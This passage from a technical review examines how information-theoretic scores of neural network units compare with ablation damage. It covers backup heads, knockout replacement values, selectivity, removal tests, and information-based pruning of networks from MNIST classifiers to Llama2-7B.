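where v_k is the change in the logit of word k, p_k the probability that the intact model gives that word, and v̄ the mean change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all the logits, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. A backup scores high because its effect grows when the primary heads are gone. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0. The method requires no correct answers, and for 141 candidate heads it takes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 evaluations of the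 model on the test prompts.

The same comparison works with information scores. If removing one unit raises another's leave-one-out score, the two are likely redundant, and a drop indicates synergy. In the five-unit layer, removing Y_1 raises the score of Y_2 from 0 to 1 bit, and removing Y_3 lowers the score of Y_4 from 1 bit to 0. But conditional co-ablation measures changes in the network's output rather than estimating mutual information, and the two can disagree, as they do for a unit with a constant activation.

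Gong and colleagues tested the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of switching off one head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads, without subtraction | 0.758 |
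| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The third row shows that the subtraction matters, since heads that were already important also have large effects after the removal. The ROC-AUC also depends on the primary set, and it fell to about 0.40 when the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage. An analyst therefore has to know the primary set in advance.

Because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place false alarms near the top. Average precision, which is more sensitive to them, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best intact-model score. The researchers also checked whether the eight top-ranked heads carried out the repair. They removed the primary heads and held these eight at their original outputs so that the eight could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared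 with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The top eight therefore appear to include undocumented heads that help with the repair.

Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the measured contribution to repair in 12 further tests covering four groups of mechanisms. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123.

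Aghilar and colleagues evaluated all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the same GPT-2 task, without choosing a primary set. One pair, a head that detects repeated words and one that continues earlier patterns, was purely redundant, with an interaction of 0.226 in the logit margin. Pattern-continuing heads paired with heads that suppress the repeated name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. One of the primary heads scored −0.235 alone but 0.783 in its best context, so testing each head alone would have missed its contribution.

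Redundancy is still hard to define when effects are measured by intervention. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) divides causal effects into these three parts and acknowledges that its definition of redundancy is ambiguous, as in partial information decomposition. Synergy can also be hard to detect in practice. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* used a synthetic network whose redundant and complementary pairs were known in advance. Switching components off singly and in pairs recovered the redundant pairs but could not reliably identify the complementary ones.

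## Checking an information ranking by switching units off

An analyst computes an information ranking from recordings of an intact network. Switching units off then shows whether the network's answers depend more on the highly ranked units than on the others. Hintze and Adami's regression on the digit networks related damage to the relay information of whole sets, so it is little evidence about the ranks of single units. Other researchers have tested rankings of individual units. Their results are mixed, partly because information lost and damage done are different quantities, even when an analyst measures both perfectly.

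### Fixed and refitted readers

The leave-one-out score assumes that, after a unit is removed, an ideal predictor learns to predict the output from the remaining units. A knockout leaves the weights above the layer unchanged, and those weights were trained with every unit working.

Suppose two units, Y_1 and Y_2, both copy a fair bit A, and the next layer returns 1 if their sum exceeds 1.2. In the intact network the sum is 0 or 2, so the output always equals A. Leaving Y_1 out loses no information, because Y_2 still gives A. But fixing Y_1 at zero makes the sum 0 or 1, so the output is always 0 and is wrong half the time. Doubling the weight from Y_2 would make the output equal A again. Amjad and colleagues likewise note that either of two identical units can replace the other if the outgoing weights change to match.

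The damaged network is itself a predictor that reads only the other units, since the fixed unit no longer varies. Its average log-loss in predicting the intact network's answers therefore splits like that of any other predictor:

log-loss after knockout = H(O|Y_−i) + misfit

The misfit is how much the damaged network's loss exceeds the best predictor's, and it is never negative. If the activations are exact and the output is computed from this layer alone, the leave-one-out score equals H(O|Y_−i). The score is therefore a lower limit on the log-loss after a knockout, but it gives no upper limit.

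A high score therefore predicts damage more reliably than a low score predicts harmlessness. By Fano's inequality, switching off a unit with a score of 0.2 bit in a ten-class network must change at least 1.9% of the answers, while switching off a unit with a score of 0 may change none or most of them. Strictly, this minimum applies to networks whose units have few possible values, because exact continuous activations usually give scores of 0. Scores computed from binned activations can violate it, because the damaged network still responds to detail that the bins discard.

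Retraining the layers above the removed unit, with everything below held fixed, reduces the misfit. Retraining the lower layers as well tests whether the network can learn to replace the unit. The input still contains whatever the removed unit detected, so another unit can learn to detect it. After full retraining, even a unit with a leave-one-out score of 1 bit may look dispensable.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, measured damage with and without retraining on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, though they ranked single connection weights by size. Disturbing the largest 10% of weights cut accuracy by 45–80% under some kinds of disturbance, compared with 3–7% for randomly chosen weights. When they deleted the largest 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its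 original level. Almost all of this lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights. Damage before retraining therefore poorly predicted which weights the network could not replace.

### Information without effect, and effect without information

Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples in which removing an informative unit leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In both, the information is about a message M, such as the label or a person's sex, that may influence the output.

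In the first case, a unit's activation follows M closely, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Removing the unit doesn't change the network's output, however much information the unit carries about M.

In the second case, a unit that carries no information about M controls whether M reaches the output. Let M be a fair bit, and let the unit's value W be 0 or −2 with equal probability, independent of M. The output is M + W, or 0 if that sum is negative, so it equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. The output then carries 0.311 bit about M. Removing the unit by fixing W at 0 makes the output always equal M, so it carries the full 1 bit, more than three times as much as before.

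The choice of target explains much of the discrepancy. The gate scores 0 in every context when the target is M, but it has a leave-one-out score of 0.5 bit when the target is the output, because an observer who knows only M cannot tell whether the output is 0 or 1 when M = 1. Similarly, with exact activations, the disconnected unit in the first example has a leave-one-out score of 0 for the output, however much information it carries when read alone. An analyst who wants to predict changes in the network's answers should therefore score units for the output.

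Even then, removing a unit can change the output for the better. If M is the true label, the network is wrong on a quarter of inputs when the gate is closed half the time, and on none when the gate is removed. The gate's score for the output correctly indicates that removing the gate changes the output, but not that the change is an improvement.

### What to put in the unit's place

Knocking out a unit means replacing its activation with some other value. Hintze and Adami point out that a random value still travels through the network, so the unit is not really disabled, and that the experimenter has to choose the distribution and range. Amjad and colleagues show that fixing unit i at a constant c is equivalent to deleting it and adding w_i c to the bias of each unit it feeds into, where w_i is the weight of the connection. Setting c = 0 leaves the biases unchanged.

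Different replacements disturb the next layer by different amounts. Fixing the unit at c changes the sum that a unit above receives by w_i(c − t), where t is the original activation. The average square of this change is

w_i² [variance of t + (mean of t − c)²]

which is smallest when c is the mean. Drawing a replacement from the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input gives twice w_i² times the variance. The table shows the average squared change for a weight of 1.

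| Activation of the unit | Zero | Mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.98 or 1.00, equally often | 0.9802 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 on a tenth of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The second unit barely varies, so it can carry little usable information, yet fixing it at zero disturbs the next layer almost as much as removing the first unit does. Fixing it at its mean avoids this. But the first unit's mean is 0, a value it never takes on real inputs, so the next layer may respond to it in ways that training did not shape. Replacing a unit's value with one drawn at random from its values on real inputs avoids that problem, but may combine the value with states of the other units that never occur alongside it.

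A small squared change doesn't guarantee little damage, because the answer depends on whether the sum crosses a threshold. In the network with two copies of A, the best replacement depends entirely on where that threshold lies:

| Threshold for the sum | Leave-one-out score | Wrong answers with zero | With the mean (0.5) | With a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |

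Experiments on trained networks have not shown one value to be best either. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in their ReLU networks trained with dropout, particularly in the second hidden layer. This makes sense because dropout sets units to zero throughout training, so the later layers learn to work with zeroed inputs. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, fixing units at their mean sometimes did less damage.

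Replacing a unit's activation with a prediction from the other units in the layer comes closest to what the leave-one-out score measures. For a copied unit, the prediction is exact, so the network's answers don't change at either threshold. If the other units don't predict a unit at all, the best linear prediction is its mean. The average squared change in the output is w_i² v_i, where v_i is the variance the other units leave unexplained. Under the Gaussian formula for a single numerical output, this product also determines the order of the leave-one-out scores.

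### Selectivity and single-unit information

Much of the work on rankings and damage goes back to a result about class selectivity, a measure adapted from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues compared a unit's average activation for its preferred class, μ_max, with its average over all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. The researchers acknowledge that it does not measure information. With ten equally frequent classes, a unit that is on for one class has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.469 bit about the label, while a unit that is on for five has a selectivity of 0.38 and carries 1 bit.

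Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In networks with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, and zeroing a highly selective unit often caused almost no rise. In 11-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. Using the mutual information between unit and class instead of selectivity gave similar results.

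Single knockouts are a weak test in a redundant layer, so this result is weaker evidence against ranking units by information than it looks. Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order, from networks trained with dropout. These networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped during training. They suggest that a network can become robust to dropout by storing just enough copies of the same information. Removing one copy would then do no damage, regardless of what it carries.

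*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes the same objection to single knockouts and adds that a knockout can only show whether selective units affect a trained network's performance, not whether the network needed to learn them. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made a network worse. These findings are about training, whereas an information ranking describes one finished network.

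### Rankings that work only within a layer

Amjad and colleagues tested rankings based on each unit's information about the label. They removed units cumulatively because removing just one from a highly redundant network often has a negligible effect. For each setting, they trained 50 networks each on digits and pictures of clothing, and 35 on CIFAR-10. They fixed units at zero in ranked order, starting from either the bottom or the top, and measured the error on test images. For comparison, they also removed units in random order.

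When the units of both hidden layers were ranked together in ReLU networks trained on digits, removing the least informative units first did more harm than removing units at random, slightly more with weight decay and much more with dropout. Single units in the first hidden layer carry less information about the class, so they fill the bottom of the combined ranking, but the second layer builds its class-specific responses from them. With dropout, most first-layer units ranked below every second-layer unit, so the procedure removed almost the whole first layer before removing any units from the second.

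Within a single layer of the ReLU networks, the ranking mostly worked. Removing units with little information did less harm than random removal, and removing units with much information did more. Amjad and colleagues describe the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside each group changes direction when someone pools the groups. Invented figures for four units show how this can happen:

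| Unit | Hidden layer | Single-unit information | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 bit | 4 points |
| B | First | 0.2 bit | 6 points |
| C | Second | 0.5 bit | 1 point |
| D | Second | 0.6 bit | 2 points |

Within each layer, switching off the more informative unit does more damage, but switching off either of the two most informative units overall does the least. So a ranking can still be useful within each layer, even though Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation across layers.

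The ranking succeeded most clearly on the CIFAR-10 networks, but they also showed its limits. Of the 250 units in the third hidden layer, about 70 were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, which had 500 units, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy classification, although 100 of them were enough for full performance. Ranking by single-unit information finds the informative group in this layer but can't identify which of its units are redundant.

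In two layers, the ranking hardly beat random removal. Units in the second layer of the digit networks carried much information individually, which suggests redundancy. Units in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks varied a great deal but carried little information alone, which suggests synergy. The leave-one-out score responds to both redundancy and synergy, but Amjad and colleagues did not calculate it. Their results were also inconclusive for sigmoid units and for networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to random removal, and choosing units by rank then made little difference.

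Overall accuracy can also change little when the network gets much worse at detecting one class. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, where removing the ten units most informative about a class reduced detection of that class by more than 40% on average. But the average damage across all classes was small.

### Removing information about a protected attribute

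Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether information scores could guide changes to a network that reduce the influence of a protected attribute, such as sex, while keeping the answers accurate. They calculated each unit's largest information over contexts, the score described earlier, for both the attribute and the true label. They then scored each outgoing connection by multiplying the unit's score by the size of the connection's weight. They measured bias as the accuracy of guessing the attribute from the network's answer, so 50% meant no bias.

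Their smallest networks had three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. In the artificial dataset for these networks, the attribute strongly influenced two of the three inputs but not the label. With a second dataset, from the 1994 US census, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers selected records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low incomes. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights on each dataset, deleted each connection in turn, and compared its score with the resulting change in accuracy or bias. A negative correlation means that deleting higher-scoring connections caused larger falls in accuracy or bias.

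| Network | Connections | Label score and accuracy | Attribute score and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | First layer | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Artificial data | Last layer | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | First layer | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Census, one hidden layer | Last layer | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | First layer | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Census, two hidden layers | Middle layer | −0.51 | −0.48 |
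| Census, two hidden layers | Last layer | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | Range over layers | −0.19 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.12 |

The scores predicted damage moderately well in the early layers of the small networks. With a correlation of −0.47, they account for 22% of the variation in bias, and with the strongest correlation, −0.77, they account for 59% of the variation in accuracy. In the last layer, the two output units represent the same yes-or-no answer, so deleting a connection to one leaves the other intact. Venkatesh and colleagues think this redundancy explains the weak correlations there. They attribute the poor result on digits to the size of the network, in which no single connection matters much.

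The results are harder to interpret because the score includes the connection weight. Deleting a large weight tends to change the output more than deleting a small one, even if both come from equally informative units. The researchers do not report a correlation for weight size alone, so the table cannot show how much the information adds beyond weight size.

A second experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers also removed whole units, ranking them by a ratio that doesn't include the weights. They divided each unit's information about the attribute by its information about the label, then gradually reduced all the outgoing weights of the units with the highest ratios. They did the same for connections, using a weighted ratio. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by only 2 points. Reversing the ratio increased bias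 and eventually reduced accuracy.

On the census data, removal by the reversed ratio cut accuracy quickly and raised bias only modestly. Venkatesh and colleagues also ran a random control on the smaller census network, and its results fell between those of the ratio and its reverse, as expected if the ranking contained real information about the effects of removal. On the digit network, the ratio again gave a better trade-off than its reverse, although the researchers had to remove more units or connections at once. Removing a group chosen by information can therefore have a predictable effect even where single removals don't.

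### Channels that other channels can replace

A knockout shows how much the network depends on a channel, and a peer replacement shows how much of that dependence other channels could take over. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* compares the two measures on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers removed 2,720 channels one at a time from three kinds of convolutional network, at three depths in each training run.

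The researchers used the Gaussian formula, −½ ln(1 − r²), as a substitute for information in nats. For a channel's task information, r is the correlation between its average activation and the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.144 nats, or 0.21 bit. To get a channel's peer overlap, they applied the same formula to its pairing with each other channel in the layer and averaged the results. Input capture is ½ ln(1 + s/σ²), where s is the variance of the channel's weighted input and σ² is an assumed noise level. They set σ² to the median of s in each layer, so the median channel scores ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats.

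The researchers call these quantities structural proxies. For task information, rankings based on the Gaussian formula agreed little with those based on a nearest-neighbour estimate, with average rank correlations of 0.099, 0.015 and 0.103 in the three kinds of network. A poor result for the proxy therefore does not necessarily mean a poor result for mutual information.

After each removal, the researchers replaced the missing activation with a linear reconstruction from eight other channels, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

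share recovered = (loss rise without channel − loss rise with reconstruction) / loss rise without channel

Among channels whose removal had raised the loss by more than 0.001, the reconstruction helped in 84.3% of cases and repaired a median of 68.7% of the damage. So most of the damage from a typical knockout occurred because later layers lacked a signal that the other channels in the same layer could have supplied. An analyst who relied on the knockout alone would overestimate the channel's unique contribution.

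The quality of the reconstruction, measured as the share of the channel's variance it explained (R²), had a rank correlation of 0.423 with the share of damage recovered, compared with 0.225 for task information. Among 1,069 channels with similar task information, the correlation was 0.218 for reconstruction quality and −0.004 for task information.

The second comparison is not decisive, because grouping channels by task information removes most of the variation in task information, so a correlation near zero is expected. The result for reconstruction quality is more useful. It shows that two channels with similar task information can differ in how easily other channels replace them. But R² measures the fit of the same reconstruction that the researchers then inserted into the network. A better copy of the missing signal would naturally repair more damage, so it is perhaps surprising that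 the correlation was not higher.

Predicting the damage itself was harder. Across 130,400 channel measurements, the size of a channel's weights explained 2.5% of the variation in damage within layers, and input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%. Among pairs of channels with similar input capture, switching off the one with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With so many pairs, the difference is clearly not due to chance, but it would help little in choosing a single channel to remove.

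The researchers also removed channels cumulatively, from 10% to 95% of the network, and retrained each reduced network for at most 200 batches of images. They plotted the remaining accuracy against the computation saved and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better. "Local" scores use input capture, peer overlap or both, and "task" scores use information about the margin.

| Basis of the ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
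|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Random order | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Size of weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |

The best local score beat the best task score in all three networks and in all 11 other combinations of network and dataset tested. In VGG-16, however, random removal beat both, and removing the smallest weights first was better still. The paper's explanation is that input capture depends mainly on weight size in VGG-16, because the other factor in the formula varies much less there than in MobileNetV2. This explanation is incomplete, since that factor varies even less in ResNet-18, where ranking by weight size did far worse than random removal.

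Comparing scores across layers may be part of the problem. All the rankings used a single threshold for the entire network, the practice that failed for Amjad and colleagues. If a score runs low in one layer, this can remove nearly all of that layer's units, whereas random removal takes a similar share from each layer. The researchers acknowledge that how removals are divided between layers affects their results.

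### How directly the experiments tested the leave-one-out score

None of these experiments tested the leave-one-out score for the output. They used related scores and mostly a different target:

| Study | Score tested | Target | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Selectivity and single-unit information | Label | Single units and channels |
| Amjad and colleagues | Single-unit information and two related measures | Label | Units, cumulatively |
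| Venkatesh and colleagues | Largest information over contexts, multiplied by weight for connections | Label and protected attribute | Connections and units |
| *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* | Gaussian proxies and reconstruction by peers | Margin of the correct class | Channels, singly and cumulatively |

Venkatesh and colleagues' score searches over contexts, including the leave-one-out context, and takes the largest value, so copied units can rank high. Peer reconstruction is closer to the leave-one-out idea, because a channel that the others reproduce exactly must score 0. A channel that they cannot reproduce may also score 0 if what is unique to it does not affect the output.

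The results support ranking units within layers and accounting for redundancy, but they don't estimate how well leave-one-out scores would predict damage in a trained network. Any ranking based only on the intact network may also be unreliable, because the study of backup heads found that some parts become important only after others fail.

### A protocol for removal tests

An analyst can test a leave-one-out ranking directly by combining the better features of these experiments:

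1. Choose one layer, rank its units on one set of images and measure damage on another.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked unit, recalculate the scores of the rest, and repeat, as in the greedy search.
3. Do the same from the top of the ranking, and then in at least ten random orders.
4. For each order, fix the removed units first at zero and then at their means, leaving all the weights unchanged.
5. Repeat the removals with a refitted reader. Keep the layers below fixed and retrain the layers above to reproduce the intact network's answers from the remaining units.
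6. Repeat the whole test on several networks trained from different starting weights.

At each step, the analyst should record the log-loss in predicting the intact network's answers and the share of answers that differ from them, both overall and for each class. Accuracy on the true labels is also useful, but it can rise when a harmful unit is removed, as in the gate example. For a layer of 20 units, testing one ascending order, one descending order and ten random orders requires evaluating at most 240 reduced layers per network for each kind of removal.

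A useful ranking gives three separate curves. Removing the lowest-ranked units first should do less damage than nearly all the random orders, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more. If the curves coincide, either the ranking has failed to distinguish the units or the units are nearly interchangeable. Adding an order based on the size of the outgoing weights would show whether the information scores improve on a method that takes much less computation. The VGG-16 results suggest that they may not.

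Comparing the fixed and refitted readers separates lost information from a mismatch between the later weights and the reduced layer. If damage is high with fixed weights but disappears after refitting, the remaining units still carry the information needed for the output, and the mismatch caused the damage. If the damage persists, the removed units probably carried information the others lack, although a reader that is too simple or badly trained can give the same result. Starting each refit from the damaged network's own weights helps guard against bad training, because that network is already one possible reader. Any refit that ends with a higher loss on its training images than it started with has failed.

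Every removal order must also be given the same amount of retraining. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* reports that a ResNet-50 network trained on 100 classes of photographs, with half its channels removed by one of the local rankings, reached 21.5% accuracy after 50 batches of retraining and 45.9% after 200. An analyst who stopped at 50 batches would have counted at least 24 percentage points of recoverable accuracy loss as permanent.

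## Scoring layers too large for the full calculation

Most layers in practical networks have many more units than the 20 in the digit networks. Hintze and Adami estimated that their greedy search could analyse 1,000 units in about a day. That is about right for the 500,500 sets involved if large sets take no longer to score than small ones. If the time per set instead grows in proportion to the number of units in it, the search takes about six weeks. The leave-one-out scores alone need only 1,001 sets, which would take about three hours on the same assumption. Computing time is therefore manageable, unlike the shortage of data.

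### Too few images to condition on 999 units

A leave-one-out score depends on comparing images that agree on every other unit. In a layer of 1,000 binary units, the other 999 have more than 10^300 possible patterns. A trained layer produces only a tiny fraction of them, but even a very orderly layer produces too many for this comparison to be practical.

Suppose each digit has one typical pattern, and each unit departs from it on just 1% of images, independently of the other units. Two images of the same digit then agree on any one unit with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The probability that they agree on all the other units is

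0.9802^19 = 0.68 in a layer of 20 units

0.9802^999 = 0.000000002 in a layer of 1,000 units

MNIST's 60,000 training images contain about 180 million pairs with the same digit, but the expected number of matching pairs in the wide layer is only 0.4. Almost every image has a unique pattern, so the counted score of almost every unit is 0. The analyst would need about 4.8 billion images for each image to have one match on average. Real units often depart from their usual states together, which makes matches more common, but each unit may also depart from its usual state on far more than 1% of images, which makes matches rarer.

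### What each shortcut leaves out

The leave-one-out score splits into three parts, as shown earlier:

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = I(O;Y_i) − I(Y_i;Y_−i) + I(Y_i;Y_−i | O)

The single-unit information is easy to estimate in a layer of any width. The remaining two terms involve all 999 other units, so most shortcuts simplify those terms.

One option is to condition on a small set S of closely related units and calculate I(O;Y_i | Y_S). Ten binary units have 1,024 patterns, or about 59 images per pattern if the images are evenly spread. The score ignores units outside S, so it is too high if those units duplicate unit i and too low if they complement it. Choosing S by correlation can easily miss complementary units. In the five-unit layer, Y_3 = N and Y_4 = B xor N are uncorrelated, so this method may leave Y_4 out of S when scoring Y_3, and Y_3 may score 0 instead of 1 bit.

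*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* found that in deeper layers, the information that could replace a channel is spread over more of the other channels, so small sets can also miss redundancy.

Pairwise scores replace the joint terms with sums over pairs of units:

score = I(O;Y_i) − α Σ_j I(Y_i;Y_j) + β Σ_j I(Y_i;Y_j | O)

The analyst chooses the weights α and β. These scores omit any relation that involves three or more units at once. For example, let the output be the pair (A,B) and let three units carry A, B and A xor B. Any two units determine the third, so every leave-one-out score is 0. But no two units share information, so each has a pairwise score of 1 bit. A common version, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), sets β to 0 and so also ignores synergy between pairs. With α = 1 and β = 0, every unit in the five-unit layer scores 0.

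The omission probably matters more in later layers. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* used Gaussian formulas to compare the extra task information from a third channel with that from a second. The ratio was 0.2 to 0.3 near the input and about 0.4 to 0.55 near the output.

An analyst can also score groups of units. Dividing 1,000 units into 50 groups of 20 reduces the number of sets to evaluate from 1,001 to 51. A group's score is at least as high as the leave-one-out score of any member. If all the copies of a unit are in one group, the score includes the information lost when they are removed together. However, it doesn't show which members matter. Grouping saves time but does little to reduce the amount of data required, because each score is still conditioned on the other 980 units.

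Replacing the output with the next layer, Z, lets a method work through the network one pair of layers at a time. If the network computes its output from Z alone, then

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) ≤ I(Z;Y_i | Y_−i)

A unit that scores 0 for the whole next layer therefore also scores 0 for the output. A high score is less informative, because later layers may discard what the unit contributes. The inequality can fail if the target is only one unit of the next layer.

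Assuming Gaussian activations lets the analyst condition on all 999 other units. This requires estimating about 500,000 covariances, which is feasible with 60,000 images, instead of the probabilities of 10^300 patterns. The method misses any dependence that doesn't show up in correlations, such as the exclusive or.

### MINT

Most large-scale uses of these shortcuts come from pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. An early example is MINT, which Ganesh and colleagues designed for the filters of convolutional networks and the units of fully connected ones. It scores the link between a filter in one layer and a filter in the next, in three steps:

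1. Estimate the dependence between the two filters' activations, given all the other filters in the earlier layer.
2. Set the weights of the link to zero if the score is below a threshold.
3. After treating every pair of adjacent layers this way, retrain the network once.

MINT keeps the conditioning on the rest of the layer but replaces the output with one filter of the next layer. It deletes links between filters, so a filter disappears only if all its outgoing links score below the threshold.

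Two adjacent layers of 1,000 filters each have a million links, so MINT scores groups of consecutive filters. With 20 groups in each layer, there are 400 scores to estimate. However, the order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, so the grouping is arbitrary too. The estimator also has to find samples that are similar in all the conditioning filters. With hundreds of these filters, even the nearest sample may be quite different, so the conditioning may be only approximate.

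| Network and dataset | Weights removed | Original accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 96.0% of the second layer | 98.59% | 98.47% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 93.98% | 93.43% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 92.55% | 93.02% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49.6% | 76.13% | 71.05% |

The first three networks lost little or no accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. ThiNet, an older method that chooses which filters to remove by how well the remaining ones can reproduce the next layer's output, removed 51.5% of the weights and reached 71.01% accuracy. The conditional score therefore had no clear advantage on ImageNet.

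### Selecting units from the output downwards

Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information*, combined three of the shortcuts: Gaussian activations, the next layer as target, and relevance minus redundancy. They start at the output layer, where they keep every unit. In the layer below, they select a fixed number of units that carry the most information about the units kept above, and they continue down to the input. Within each layer they add one unit at a time, choosing the unit d with the highest value of

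I(d; kept above) − α I(d; already selected) + β I(d; already selected | kept above)

This procedure connects every layer to the output, but only through a chain of approximations. Fan and colleagues tested it on a 1.1-billion-parameter network that translates English into French. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with human reference translations. The full network scored 43.3. They report the pruned results below as obtained without retraining.

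| Remaining size | Network trained at that size | Pruned by information | Pruned by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.8 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| 8.5% | 37.9 | 39.6 | 37.3 |
| 3.2% | 32.4 | 34.9 | 32.3 |

Pruning by information worked better than pruning by weight size or training a small network from scratch, and the advantage was larger for smaller networks. In a separate test on question answering, α = 0.4 gave the best results and β made little difference. This is weak evidence that synergy is rare, because the Gaussian formula detects synergy only when it appears in correlations.

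Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) developed mutual information preserving pruning (MIPP), which also works across layers. According to *MI-PRUN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MIPP uses activations to remove whole structures while preserving the information shared between neurons in different layers. It works before or after training, and the pruned network can still be retrained.

Zhang and colleagues object that MIPP, MINT and several other methods measure information only between pairs of units, and so ignore dependencies among larger groups. The objection applies to the method that Huang and colleagues proposed for language models, but not to MINT, which conditions on all the other filters in the layer.

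### Deleting redundant units in a language model

Huang and colleagues ignore the output and look only for units that duplicate each other. Their basic algorithm picks two units at random, estimates the information they share, and deletes one if the value reaches a threshold. (The caption of their diagram has the opposite rule, deleting a unit when the shared information is below the threshold.)

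For larger layers they convert shared information into distance:

d(Y_k,Y_l) = A exp(−I(Y_k;Y_l))

where A is a constant. They place the units in a space that approximates these distances, group nearby units into clusters, and keep the unit closest to the centre of each cluster. Because the placement involves chance, they repeat it with 500 random seeds and keep the version whose activations are distributed most like the original's.

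The basic algorithm would delete one copy of A from the five-unit layer and keep the other four units, including the useless Y_5, without losing any information. Clustering is riskier because the analyst fixes the number of clusters. With three clusters, the copies of A share one, and Y_3, Y_4 and Y_5 have to share the other two even though no two of them are related. Clustering may then delete Y_3 or Y_4 and lose B.

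The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny, a language model with two transformer blocks and 512 units in the hidden layer of each feed-forward network. They reduced its computation to 40% of the original without retraining. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 83.2% to 82.6%, while random deletion reduced it to 80.7%. The method's advantage over random deletion was larger on a question-answering task, where accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2%, compared with 67.2% for random deletion.

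Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary correlation in place of mutual information. Mutual information did better on four of the five tasks when few units remained, but the choice mattered much less when many remained. They suggest that units in a large network have many substitutes, so deleting any one of several works about equally well. A good result after light pruning is therefore weak evidence that the score used to choose the units is a good one.

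### Removing whole blocks

A large language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much information each block's input and output share, and remove the blocks that share the most, because they expect those blocks to change their input little. A leave-one-out ranking instead removes the unit with the lowest score.

By the data processing inequality, a run of adjacent blocks can't preserve more information about its input than its first block does. Two blocks that each seem harmless may lose much more together, so the method also scores runs as wholes. A 32-block model has 528 possible runs, and the search limits how many of them it has to score:

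1. Mark the N blocks that share the most information between input and output for removal, and the next N as alternatives.
2. Split the marked blocks into runs of adjacent blocks.
3. For each run, list other runs of the same length from both sets, and shortlist them by adding up the single-block values.
4. Estimate the information across each shortlisted run directly, and mark the non-overlapping runs with the highest total.
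5. Repeat from step 2 until the marked blocks stop changing.

To remove five blocks from Llama2-7B, the search first marked blocks 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28, then selected blocks 24 to 28. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as globally optimal, but the search can miss the best combination because it checks only some of the runs.

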